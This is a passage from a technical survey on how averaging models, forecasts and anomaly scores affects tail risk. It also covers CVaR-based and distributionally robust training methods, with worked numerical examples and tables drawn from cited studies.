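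Chen and colleagues also proved that if identically distributed losses have a finite mean, their average can't have quantiles at least as high as a single loss's at every level unless all the losses are always equal. This holds however the losses depend on one another. The proof relies on the convexity of CVaR, which means that averaging can't raise it. If averaging raised some quantiles and lowered none, CVaR would rise for some α. With an infinite mean, CVaR is infinite both before and after averaging, so the convexity guarantee still holds but doesn't rule out higher quantiles.

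For a below 1, the harm grows with the number of losses. When n such losses have an average above some very high level x, the usual reason is that one of them exceeds nx. Any of the n losses could be the large one, so the probability is about

n × (nx)^(−a) = n^(1−a) × x^(−a).

This is n^(1−a) times the probability for a single loss. With a = 0.5, averaging four losses doubles the probability of exceeding a very high level and multiplies the very high quantiles by four. If a is above 1, the factor is below 1, so averaging makes very high losses less likely. At a = 1 the factor is 1, but averaging still raises the probability of exceeding every finite level, as in the rise from 10% to 11.5%.

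Chen and colleagues extended the result to losses that follow a Pareto distribution with an infinite mean if some rare event, such as an earthquake, occurs and are zero if it doesn't. The events can depend on each other in any way. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that when independent positive losses follow such a distribution only above some threshold, averaging them still raises the probability of exceeding any level above that threshold.

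### From averaged losses to averaged predictions

These theorems concern averages of losses, not of predictions. Under absolute error, the loss of the average prediction equals the average of the members' losses if all members err in the same direction, but in general errors can cancel.

Averaging doesn't always make large errors less likely, even when positive and negative errors can cancel. Chen and colleagues cite a result by the economist Rustam Ibragimov on errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative and follow combinations of symmetric stable distributions, whose sums keep the same shape as their parts. If these errors have no finite mean, averaging them makes large errors in both directions at least as likely as they are for a single prediction. In the borderline case of the Cauchy distribution, which has a tail index of 1, the average of several independent predictions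 has exactly the same distribution as one prediction. Mattei and Garreau point out that an ensemble of such predictors therefore performs the same at every size, under any loss function.

### Capped losses and gains

Real losses usually have a maximum, such as the total value of a company, and a capped loss has a finite mean. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, showed that averaging can still raise most quantiles. If n equally weighted losses each have a cap of C, averaging raises the probability of exceeding any level between the minimum loss and C/n. The cap makes no difference in this range because a single loss at the cap brings the average to at least C/n.

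With a = 1 and a cap of 1,000, averaging two losses raises every quantile below the 99.8% level, and averaging ten raises every quantile below the 99% level. But each loss now has a finite mean of 7.9, so the convexity guarantee applies and averaging cannot raise CVaR. For two losses, averaging raises the 95% quantile from 20 to 21.7 and lowers the CVaR at α = 0.05 from 98 to 87. A bank that sets its reserves by the 95% quantile would need more capital after diversifying, even though its average loss in the worst 5% of cases had fallen.

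Averaging raises every quantile whether the numbers are losses or gains, but higher quantiles are better for gains. Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that each additional Pareto gain with an infinite mean improves every quantile of an equally weighted average. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore spread their investment as evenly as possible over such gains, whatever their attitude to risk. The 2022 theorem implies that the same person should hold only one such loss instead of a mix. By the same argument, averaging would improve every quantile of a reward with this kind of upper tail, including the low quantiles that represent the worst outcomes.

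An infinite mean alone does not guarantee that every additional member has this effect. The St Petersburg lottery pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its mean is infinite. The average of two tickets is at least as high as a single ticket at every quantile. But the average of three pays less than 8 with probability 76.2%, compared with 75% for a single ticket, so it is lower at some quantiles.

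### Losses that are not convex

The zero-one loss isn't convex, so the first step of the guarantee fails for classification accuracy. Mattei and Garreau found that the effect of averaging then depends on the ensemble's asymptotic prediction for each case, which is the prediction it approaches as more independently produced members are added.

For a smooth loss L and a single numerical prediction, the expected loss of an ensemble with K members is approximately

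L(m) + L″(m)σ²/(2K),

where m is the asymptotic prediction, σ² is the variance between members and L″(m) is the curvature of the loss at m. If the curvature is positive, variation between members adds to the expected loss, so averaging helps by reducing it. If the curvature is negative, variation lowers the expected loss. Some members land closer to the truth by luck, and they improve by more than the members on the other side deteriorate. Averaging removes these lucky predictions.

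Mattei and Garreau proved that, for independent members with finite moments up to the fifth, an ensemble eventually keeps improving as members are added if the loss is convex at the asymptotic prediction, and eventually keeps getting worse if the loss is concave there. Many losses designed to limit the influence of outliers resemble squared error for small errors but level off for large ones, so they are convex near the truth and concave far from it. Under such a loss, averaging lowers the loss on cases where the ensemble is already nearly right and raises it on cases where the ensemble is far off.

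Mattei and Garreau illustrate this with film ratings. For an earlier study, about 450 people had predicted the Rotten Tomatoes audience score, out of 100, of each of 20 films several months before its release. Mattei and Garreau averaged random samples of between 1 and 50 predictions and repeated this 10,000 times. For the three films that they discuss in most detail, the squared error fell as the crowd grew. Two other losses, which level off and are concave for errors above 10 points, also fell for *Ghost in the Shell*, where the crowd's average was within 10 points of the real score. Both rose for *John Wick 2* and *Beauty and the Beast*, where the average was more than 10 points away.

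The people, films and predictions were the same, so the choice of loss alone determined whether larger crowds looked better or worse. Mattei and Garreau set the 10-point threshold themselves, though. The experiment confirms that the theorem describes real predictions, but it doesn't show how often ensembles are far enough from the truth for averaging to do harm.

### Classification accuracy

The zero-one loss is discontinuous, so the smooth-loss theorem doesn't apply to it. A classifier's margin is its score for the true class minus its score for a wrong class. With two classes, an ensemble is wrong if its average margin is zero or less. As the ensemble grows, its average margin approaches the expected margin, so the probability of an error approaches 0 if the expected margin is positive and 1 if it is negative.

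Mattei and Garreau proved that, under further technical conditions, the error probability eventually only rises or only falls as the ensemble grows. They also proved that, with more than two classes, accuracy eventually worsens if the true class has a lower average score than every other class. Their theorem doesn't cover cases in which the true class has the second-highest average score out of ten.

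Simple votes can violate the technical conditions, so adding a model can raise the error rate. If two models are each right 90% of the time, err independently, and a tie counts as an error, the pair is right only 81% of the time, while three such models are right 97.2% of the time. Condorcet noticed this problem with even-sized juries in 1785. Mattei and Garreau showed that if models can abstain, the error rate eventually falls steadily as models are added, because ties can then occur with odd numbers of models too.

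They also tested their theorems on a medical task, distinguishing melanomas from benign skin lesions in 28-by-28-pixel images. They trained a small convolutional network on 1,548 images and tested it on 443. The network used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers. They kept dropout on during testing so they could average many different predictions from one network.

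Averaging more predictions lowered the log-loss, as the convexity of the loss requires. Accuracy showed no clear trend over the whole test set, but it rose on images that the asymptotic prediction classified correctly and fell on those it classified wrongly. The sigmoid loss, a smooth approximation of the zero-one loss, fell on the first group and rose on the second, and its average over the whole test set appeared to fall.

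Part of this split follows from how the researchers defined the two sets. As an ensemble grows, its accuracy must approach 0% on images that the asymptotic prediction gets wrong. The experiment therefore shows that opposite trends can occur while overall accuracy stays flat, but it doesn't show that averaging harms an identifiable group of patients. A group defined in advance, such as patients with darker skin, would probably contain images from both sets.

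### A majority vote on easy and hard cases

Majority voting can raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on one group of cases. Suppose 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard. Three models are each right on 90% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, and their errors are independent within each type. Each case has two possible answers, and the ensemble picks the majority answer.

If each model is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2% for easy cases and 0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2% for hard cases. Overall accuracy rises from 85% to 91%, but accuracy on hard cases falls by nearly five percentage points.

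| Number of models | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 91.0% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 92.7% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.0% | 90.2% |

Voting amplifies whichever answer is more common, which is the right one on easy cases and the wrong one on hard cases. Overall accuracy peaks at seven models because larger ensembles have almost no errors left to correct on easy cases but still lose accuracy on hard ones. A developer who chose the ensemble's size by overall accuracy would use seven models, which would raise the error rate on hard cases from 60% for a single model to 71%.

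Here, using three models instead of one lowers the CVaR of the zero-one loss at α = 0.20 from 0.75 to 0.45 but raises the worst-group error rate from 60% to 64.8%. The CVaR of the zero-one loss depends only on the overall error rate, so it can fall even when the worst group's error rate rises.

The result also depends on the loss. Suppose the developer reports each answer's share of the votes as its probability instead of choosing a winner. On hard cases, the expected squared error of the probability for the correct answer then falls from 0.60 with one model to 0.44 with three. Squared error is convex, so the guarantee applies separately to every group. The ensemble's probabilities improve for the hard group even though its final decisions get worse. When one of the three models votes for the correct answer, that answer gets a probability of one third, which has a lower squared error than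 zero, but it still loses the vote.

A group's average accuracy isn't enough to predict whether voting will harm the group. Suppose each model has an 80% chance of being right on half of the group's cases and no chance on the other half. Average accuracy is again 40%, but a vote of three models raises it to 44.8%, because voting improves the first half and can't make the second half worse. With more than two possible answers, a large ensemble can also be right on a case where each model is right only 40% of the time, if the wrong votes are spread over several answers. Researchers have therefore measured how ensembles of neural networks affect particular groups, as a later section describes.

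### Which assumptions real ensembles meet

Many ensembles have exchangeable members, including random forests, whose members are decision trees built with random variation, and sets of networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights. Boosting doesn't produce exchangeable members, because it trains each new model to correct the previous ones. Models that the developer already knows to differ in quality aren't exchangeable either. In both cases, Mattei and Garreau recommend a weighted average. The convexity guarantee doesn't need exchangeability, and it also applies to weighted averages as long as the members' risks are averaged with the same weights.

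Infinite expected losses are much less likely in machine learning. Zero-one loss and the Brier score have a maximum, so their means are finite. The log-loss has no maximum, but its mean is infinite only if its tail is very heavy. For example, if the share of cases with a log-loss above t shrank like 1/t, one case in 100 would have a loss above 100, meaning that the model gave the outcome that occurred a probability below 10^(−43). Keeping every forecast probability above one in a million limits the log-loss to less than 13.8.

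The financial costs of errors can have much heavier tails. Chen and Wang collect tail index estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and nuclear accidents, and about 0.85 for the costs of fighting wildfires in Alberta, Canada. An insurer that pools claims from many companies averages these costs, so the infinite-mean results may apply to its portfolio. Averaging several models' predictions before making one decision doesn't average the costs.

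Independence is harder to judge because the examples and theorems use it differently. Mattei and Garreau consider one case and one training set at a time. Networks trained on that set with different random seeds give predictions for the case that vary independently, so the theorems' independence assumption holds by design. The two-predictor example instead requires that, across cases, one model's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Models with the same training data and architecture rarely satisfy this, because some cases are difficult for all of them. Even in the voting example, where errors are independent within each type of case, two models are both wrong in 4.5% of all cases, compared with 2.25% if their errors were independent overall.

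Models may also agree within a type of case. Suppose all three models give the same answer on a random half of the easy cases and a random half of the hard cases, and vote independently on the rest. Voting then raises overall accuracy from 85% to 88%, instead of to the 91% reached when they vote independently on every case. It lowers accuracy on hard cases from 40% to 37.6%, instead of to 35.2%. This agreement halves both the overall benefit of voting and the harm to the hard group.

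## Pooling probability forecasts and anomaly scores

An anomaly detector gives each case a score, and people usually act only on the highest scores. A probability forecast is a distribution of possible outcomes, and there is more than one way to average distributions. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that combined forecasts are usually more accurate on average than the separate ones. But two combinations of the same forecasts can have the same mean and very different high quantiles.

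### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Suppose two forecasts of tomorrow's highest temperature are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 2°C, one with a mean of 27°C and the other with a mean of 33°C. A linear pool averages their probabilities. The warmer forecast gives a 15.9% chance of exceeding 35°C and the cooler one almost none, so the pool gives 7.9%. Quantile averaging instead averages the temperatures at each probability level. The forecasts' 99% quantiles are 31.7°C and 37.7°C, so the combined 99% quantile is 34.7°C.

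| Measure | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30.0°C | 30.0°C |
| Standard deviation | 3.6°C | 2.0°C |
| Chance of exceeding 35°C | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| 95% quantile | 35.6°C | 33.3°C |
| 99% quantile | 37.1°C | 34.7°C |

The pool has two peaks, near 27°C and 33°C. Its variance is the average variance of the forecasts, 4, plus the variance of their means, 9. The quantile average of two normal distributions is another normal distribution, whose standard deviation is the average of theirs, so its spread does not depend on how far apart the forecasts' means are.

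The pinball loss is convex, so the convexity guarantee applies to the quantile average at every level, but not to the quantiles of a linear pool. If the temperature is 30°C, the pinball loss at the 99% level is 0.071 for the pool and 0.047 for the quantile average. If it is 37°C, the losses are 0.001 and 2.32. The pool's higher quantile gives a slightly larger loss on ordinary days and a much smaller one on very hot days. If these were the only two outcomes, the pool would have the lower average loss whenever more than about 1% of days with these forecasts reached 37°C.

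### Too wide or too narrow

Which combination is better depends on whether the original forecasts have the right spread. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, measure this by the variance of the probability that each forecast gave to outcomes no higher than the observed one. For a calibrated forecast of a continuous quantity, these probabilities are distributed evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. A forecast is neutrally dispersed if the variance is 1/12, overdispersed (too wide) if smaller and underdispersed (too narrow) if larger.

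They proved that a linear pool of neutrally dispersed forecasts is overdispersed if every forecast has a positive weight, the forecasts sometimes differ, and outcomes' positions in each forecast cover the whole range from 0 to 1. This follows because an outcome's position in the pool is the weighted average of its positions in the separate forecasts, and an average of imperfectly correlated numbers with equal variances has a smaller variance than each of them. In an equal pool of two forecasts, for example, an outcome can exceed the pool's 99% quantile only if it lies above the 98% quantile of both.

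Lichtendahl and co-authors proposed quantile averaging as a remedy in 2013. They proved that it gives a lower variance than the linear pool, and it did well on surveys of professional economic forecasters. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, describe this work and the objection by Roger Cooke and others that the quantile average can be too narrow if the original forecasts already are. These critics found the linear pool noticeably more accurate in studies of expert judgement from several fields.

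Disagreement between forecasts can reveal that they are too narrow. If the two temperature forecasts were calibrated and their errors independent, their means would differ by 6°C or more on only about 3% of days. Positively correlated errors would make such gaps rarer. If gaps of this size are common, at least one forecaster is understating the uncertainty, but quantile averaging does not widen the pooled forecast to reflect this.

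Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, calculates how much wider a pool of calibrated forecasts is than it should be. In one example, the outcome is the sum of three independent normal variables, each with variance 1, and some noise. Each of three forecasters sees a different one of these variables and issues the correct distribution given that information. The average of their means has an expected squared error of 2.83. A calibrated forecast with that mean would also have an average variance of 2.83, but the linear pool's average variance is 4.17 and the quantile average's is 3.5.

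The pool's excess of 1.33 is twice the average disagreement between the forecasts, measured by the variance of their means. Disagreement counts twice because it widens the pool and because averaging the means reduces the error by the same amount. Quantile averaging avoids the widening but keeps the original spread, which is too wide for the more accurate combined mean. In this example, outcomes exceed its 99% quantile only about 0.5% of the time, instead of 1%.

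Krüger proved that, under mild conditions, quantile averaging can't produce a fully calibrated forecast from calibrated members either. A forecast that is too wide can still be more accurate than a calibrated one. He measured accuracy by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. In simulations of the same example, the linear pool scored 0.96 and the quantile average 0.95, compared with 1.05 for a single calibrated forecaster.

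### Angular combining

Taylor and Meng proposed angular combining, a compromise between the linear pool and quantile averaging. On a graph of cumulative probability against temperature, the linear pool averages the forecasts' curves vertically, at each temperature, and quantile averaging averages them horizontally, at each probability. Angular combining averages the points where a sloping line crosses the curves. The line's angle ranges from 0°, which gives quantile averaging, to 90°, which gives the linear pool. A developer can choose the angle by testing different values on past forecasts.

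For the two temperature forecasts, suppose the line falls by one percentage point of probability per degree Celsius. The combined 99% quantile is then 36.1°C, more than halfway from the quantile average to the pool, but the standard deviation rises only from 2.0°C to 2.2°C. A small angle can change the tails a lot and the centre very little because the curves are steep in the middle and almost flat in the tails. The sloping line crosses them at nearly the same probability in the middle, but at more similar temperatures in the tails.

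Taylor and Meng proved that angular combining produces a forecast whose mean is the average of the individual forecasts' means and whose variance is always lower than the linear pool's. Its variance is higher than that of quantile averaging if the individual forecasts have the same symmetric, single-peaked shape and the same spread. They tested it on weekly forecasts of Covid deaths in the United States from many research teams, measuring accuracy by the average pinball loss over 23 quantiles. They set the angle for each series using earlier weeks.

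| Improvement over the linear pool | Quantile average | Angular average |
|---|---|---|
| National total | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| 17 states with the most deaths | −8.6% | 1.0% |
| 17 states in the middle | −2.2% | 0.9% |
| 17 states with the fewest deaths | −4.9% | 0.1% |

(The states include the District of Columbia.)

Across all the series, quantile averaging had a worse overall score than the linear pool but was more accurate at the most extreme upper quantiles. Angular combining also did particularly well in the tails, while the linear pool was more competitive in the centre.

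The best angle varied widely, staying close to 0° for Florida and close to 90° for Texas. A fixed angle of 67.5° did better than the fitted angles in all four groups, which suggests the records were too short to estimate the angle well. With several years of hourly electricity prices, fitted angles were more reliable. Angular averaging was significantly more accurate than the linear pool for 16 of the 24 hours of the day and significantly less accurate for none, although the average gain was only 0.6%.

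### Pooling to steady a simulated tail

A linear pool can also cancel random errors in the tail. A generative model that simulates market returns may exaggerate rare losses at one checkpoint (a version saved during training) and miss them at the next. Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Diachronic Sample Integration*, pooled 1,000 samples from 20 checkpoints instead of drawing them all from one. They then estimated value at risk and CVaR at α = 0.05 for 65 trading strategies.

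For a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, the average relative error on artificial data fell from 7.7% to 3.7%. Even 1,000 samples drawn from the true distribution gave an error of 3.1%, so little room for improvement remained. On real market data, pooling roughly halved the diffusion model's error.

Pooling barely helped two other kinds of generator. On the artificial data, the first one's error fell from 17.3% to 16.6%, and the second one's from 5.1% to 5.0%. The first generator's checkpoints tended to err in the same direction, so their errors couldn't cancel. The second generator's checkpoints had such strongly correlated errors that pooling them helped only as much as pooling about 15% as many independent checkpoints.

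### Average and maximum anomaly scores

An anomaly detector gives higher scores to cases that look more unusual, and an analyst usually has time to investigate only the top few. A combined score can therefore be accurate for most cases and still fail if it ranks a real anomaly just below the cases the analyst checks.

Suppose ten detectors give ordinary cases independent scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One anomaly raises only one detector's score, by 6. Another raises all ten scores by 2. The analyst sets the alarm level so that 1% of ordinary cases exceed it.

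Two hybrids divide the detectors into groups, here five pairs. The average of maxima takes the higher score in each pair and averages the five results. The maximum of averages takes the mean of each pair and keeps the highest mean. The table gives the expected combined score of each anomaly and two alarm levels. The second alarm level applies if one detector later develops a fault and gives a score of 8 to 2% of ordinary cases.

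| | Average | Average of maxima | Maximum of averages | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly seen by one detector | 0.60 | 1.65 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Anomaly seen by all ten | 2.00 | 2.56 | 2.82 | 3.54 |
| Alarm level, no fault | 0.74 | 1.44 | 2.03 | 3.09 |
| Alarm level, one faulty detector | 0.89 | 2.05 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

Without the fault, the average typically misses the anomaly that only one detector picks up, while the other three methods typically catch both anomalies. With the fault, the maximum puts the false scores of 8 at the top of the list, so the analyst has to raise the alarm level above both real anomalies and misses them. The maximum of averages also misses both. The average and the average of maxima still catch the anomaly that all ten detectors pick up, but miss the other.

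No method that uses only the ten scores can distinguish a correct lone warning from a false one of the same size. The analyst needs to know how reliable each detector is, or to decide which mistake is worse. Averaging is safer when single detectors often raise false alarms, while taking the maximum is safer if the detectors are well tested and missing an anomaly would be very harmful.

*DCSO* (Zhao and Hryniewicki, 2019) reports that Charu Aggarwal and Saket Sathe explain this trade-off in terms of bias and variance. Bias is systematic error, such as a consistently low score for a well-hidden anomaly, and variance is random variation between detectors. Averaging lowers variance, but poor detectors can cancel out the good ones. The maximum can lower bias by keeping the one high score that reveals a hidden anomaly, but it also keeps the largest random errors, so its results are less stable.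 The hybrids are designed to reduce both bias and variance.

Zhao and Hryniewicki compared these methods on ten public datasets. They used 20 versions of one detector, the local outlier factor, which compares the density of cases around a given case with the density around its neighbours. Each version used a different number of neighbours, and the hybrids used five groups of four versions. Each figure below is the percentage of real anomalies among the top-ranked cases, averaged over 20 random splits of the data.

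| Dataset | Average | Average of maxima | Maximum of averages | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 25.1 | 29.5 | 27.0 | 35.5 |
| Thyroid | 39.4 | 37.3 | 39.0 | 25.9 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 31.6 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 31.1 |

The average beat the maximum on five of the ten datasets and lost to it on the other five. The maximum was better by more than ten percentage points on Letter and worse by more than ten on Thyroid, but the two methods had nearly equal means over all ten datasets. The average of maxima beat the plain average on seven datasets and the maximum on eight.

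The evidence for the hybrids is still weak. Zhao and Hryniewicki tested ten combination methods, including four of their own that select detectors separately for each case. They found a significant difference among the ten, but no pair differed significantly in a follow-up test. All 20 detectors were also versions of the same method, so the experiment provides little evidence about ensembles in which one detector is much noisier than the rest or can detect anomalies that the others can't. Anomalies also weren't rare in some of the datasets, making up 35% of the cases in one and 32% in another.

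## Optimising the tail through risk measures and worst-case distributions

To reduce severe failures, a developer who trusts the training data can minimise a risk measure that gives bad outcomes more weight than the mean does. If future cases may not resemble the training data, the developer can use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a chosen ambiguity set. For CVaR and many other risk measures, the two methods are equivalent when the ambiguity set is chosen to match the risk measure.

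### CVaR as a worst-case expected loss

If four equally likely cases have losses of 0, 0, 1 and 3, their mean loss is 1. Their CVaR at α = 0.5 is 2, the average of the two worst losses.

Now suppose the probabilities of the four cases can change, but none can rise to more than 1/α times its original value. With α = 0.5, each case starts with a probability of 0.25 and can reach at most 0.5. The expected loss is highest when the largest loss gets its maximum probability, then the next largest, until the probabilities add up to 1. The losses of 3 and 1 then have a probability of 0.5 each and the zeros have none, so the expected loss is 2, the same as the CVaR.

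The same argument works for any N equally likely cases. Each weight can be at most 1/(αN), so filling the total takes αN cases, and the worst choice is the worst share α. This is the dual form of CVaR:

CVaR = max over q of Σ qᵢLᵢ, with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/(αN) and Σ qᵢ = 1.

The dual form also handles tails that end partway through a case. At α = 0.3, the loss of 3 can get at most 0.83 of the weight, so the loss of 1 gets the remaining 0.17 and the CVaR is 2.67. Rockafellar and Uryasev split cases in the same way when they extended CVaR to discrete losses.

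*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes CVaR as an expectation under a "worst-case perturbed distribution". A developer can therefore set α = 0.1 either to focus on the worst tenth of cases or to guard against a change in the population in which any kind of case could become up to ten times as common.

### The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

The worst cases change whenever the model changes, so a training method based directly on the definition would have to keep sorting the whole dataset. Rockafellar and Uryasev replaced the sorting with one extra number, a threshold η:

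CVaR = min over η of η + E[(L − η)₊]/α.

Here (L − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. The table applies the formula to the four losses at α = 0.5.

| η | Average excess over η | η + excess/0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

The minimum is 2, as before, and every η from 0 to 1 attains it. The lowest of these values, 0, is the 50% quantile.

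Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the dual form and this formula side by side. To see why they agree, take any permitted weights q and any η:

Σ qᵢLᵢ = η + Σ qᵢ(Lᵢ − η) ≤ η + Σ qᵢ(Lᵢ − η)₊ ≤ η + E[(L − η)₊]/α.

The first inequality replaces negative terms with zero, and the second uses the cap on the weights. The formula is therefore at least the expected loss under any permitted reweighting. The two sides are equal when η is the quantile, every case above it has the maximum weight and every case below it has none.

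### Which risk measures have an ambiguity set

Under a technical continuity condition, every coherent risk measure, not just CVaR, is the worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the proof to Artzner and colleagues and Freddy Delbaen.

A worst-case expected loss must be subadditive because the sum of two losses is evaluated under a single distribution, whereas each loss considered separately can have its own worst distribution. The quantile isn't subadditive, so it can't be expressed as a worst-case expected loss over any ambiguity set.

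Kuhn and colleagues also connect DRO with ambiguity aversion, the preference for known risks over unknown ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix. The worst-case criterion resembles how these people choose, but the resemblance doesn't show that it is a good way to train a model.

### Sets that change the weights

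Early work on DRO used sets of distributions defined by a few known statistics. In 1958, Herbert Scarf studied the newsvendor problem for a shop that knows only the mean and variance of demand. Worst-case estimates over such a set can be very pessimistic. If only a loss's mean μ and standard deviation σ are known, its CVaR at α = 0.05 could be as high as μ + 4.36σ, compared with μ + 2.06σ for a normal distribution. To reach that limit, 5% of the losses would have to equal μ + 4.36σ and all the others would have to share a single value just below the mean.

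Kuhn and colleagues point out that ample data could rule out many of the distributions in such a set. Researchers therefore turned to balls, which contain every distribution within a chosen radius of the training data. A developer can shrink the radius to make the method less cautious.

A chi-squared ball limits the average squared change in the weights. Levy and colleagues define it by (1/2N) Σ (Nqᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ, where Nqᵢ is a case's new weight divided by its old one. Let dᵢ = Nqᵢ − 1. These changes average zero, and their mean square is at most 2ρ. The new expected loss is the old mean plus the covariance between the changes and the losses, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The worst-case expected loss is therefore

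mean + √(2ρ × variance),

as long as no weight would have to be negative. The four losses have a variance of 1.5, so a radius of 0.12 gives 1 + √0.36 = 1.6. This penalty counts variation on both sides of the mean, including cases on which the model does unusually well.

A Kullback-Leibler ball limits the average of log(Nqᵢ) under the new weights. At the worst distribution, moving a little weight from case j to case i can't bring any further gain, so the gain in loss, Lᵢ − Lⱼ, must equal the extra divergence multiplied by some constant τ. This gives

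qᵢ/qⱼ = exp((Lᵢ − Lⱼ)/τ),

and weights therefore grow exponentially with the loss. For the four losses, a radius of 0.40 doubles the weight for each extra unit of loss. Replacing the limit on the divergence with a penalty gives the tilted risk described earlier.

| Objective | Weights on losses 0, 0, 1, 3 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| Chi-squared ball, ρ = 0.12 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.25, 0.45 | 1.6 |
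| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| Kullback-Leibler ball, radius 0.40 | 0.08, 0.08, 0.17, 0.67 | 2.17 |

The table shows how each method spreads weight across the losses. CVaR gives the losses of 1 and 3 the same weight, while exponential weighting gives the loss of 3 four times as much weight as the loss of 1. The table doesn't show which method is the most cautious, because the weighted losses depend on the chosen radii.

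All of these sets protect against poor performance on rare subpopulations in the training data, because they allow the rare cases to become more common. They give no direct protection against new inputs, such as images from a scanner that no training hospital used, because they only reweight existing cases.

### Wasserstein balls

A Wasserstein ball allows the data points themselves to move. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other.

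Suppose a model predicts a number from one input x by multiplying it by w, and the loss is the absolute error. Moving an input by one unit changes the prediction by |w|. If the inputs can move by ρ on average, the worst-case expected loss is therefore

mean loss + ρ|w|.

With ρ = 0.1 and w = 5, the possible movement adds 0.5 to the loss. Minimising this sum is ordinary ERM with a penalty on large weights, a common form of regularisation. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) uses this equivalence for linear models and convex losses with bounded slope. *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) surveys how distributionally robust optimisation relates to both regularisation and risk aversion.

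Squared error has no maximum slope, so its worst case over this ball is infinite. Moving a share δ of the data by ρ/δ uses the whole allowance but adds roughly w²ρ²/δ to the expected loss, which grows without limit as δ shrinks. The worst case is finite if the ball limits the average squared distance instead. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses such a ball for quadratic losses and minimises the worst-case CVaR rather than the worst-case mean.

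Combining the two kinds of protection can make the penalty much larger. In the absolute-error example, all the movement can fall on the worst fraction α of cases, so the penalty on CVaR is ρ|w|/α, which is 20 times the penalty on the mean when α = 0.05.

Wasserstein balls protect against shifted inputs. Kuhn and colleagues relate them to adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on inputs altered to mislead it. Wasserstein balls give much less protection to a rare group whose inputs are far from everyone else's. If two groups are 10 units apart, a radius of 0.1 allows at most 1% of the probability to move from one to the other.

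### Predefined groups

Group DRO's ambiguity set contains every mixture of groups that the developer defines in advance. A mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group, and Group DRO minimises that group's loss. If one group contains the losses 0 and 1 and another contains 0 and 3, the worst-group loss is 1.5. This is below the CVaR of 2 because the worse group also includes a loss of 0.

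One training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each batch, it multiplies each group's weight by an exponential function of that group's loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and updates the model on the weighted loss. A group whose loss stays high gains weight until the model improves on it.

Group DRO protects against changes in the groups' proportions. One wrong label also affects it less than it affects CVaR, since each case in a group of 1,000 contributes only a thousandth of the group's average loss. But the developer needs to know which group every training case belongs to. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) cites an argument by Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues that this information is often missing. Group DRO also can't protect an unlabelled minority within a group, because the minority's losses are averaged with the rest of the group's.

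### Training the model and the threshold together

Meng and Gower describe a simple training algorithm based on the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. It is stochastic gradient descent on the model and η together, with a step size λ:

1. Draw a training example at random and compute its loss.
2. If the loss is at or below η, leave the model unchanged and lower η by λ.
3. If the loss is above η, move the model by λ/α times the gradient, in the direction that reduces the loss, and raise η by λ(1 − α)/α.
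4. Reduce λ and repeat. At the end, average the models from all the steps.

With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, an example below the threshold η lowers η by 0.01, and one above it raises η by 0.19. These changes balance when one example in 20 is above η, so η stays close to the 95% quantile.

Examples below the threshold have zero excess loss, and a small change in the model keeps it at zero, so they contribute no gradient for the model. At α = 0.05, about 95% of examples leave the model unchanged and each of the others moves it 20 times as far as under ERM with the same step size, which makes the updates much noisier.

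For convex losses, the known bound on the number of gradient computations this algorithm needs is proportional to 1/α². Levy and colleagues reduced the bound to 1/α and proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can do better in the worst case. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.05 then multiplies the bound by 10 instead of 100.

Their simplest method doesn't need η. It draws a small batch and updates the model on the worst share α of its examples. This underestimates CVaR because a small batch often contains no extreme cases. For the losses 0, 0, 1 and 3 at α = 0.5, batches of two have an average CVaR of 1.625 instead of 2, and batches of one give the plain mean of 1. But in experiments on recognising digits and ordinary images, Levy and colleagues found the error negligible even with batches as small as 10. Their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that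 use all the data at every step.

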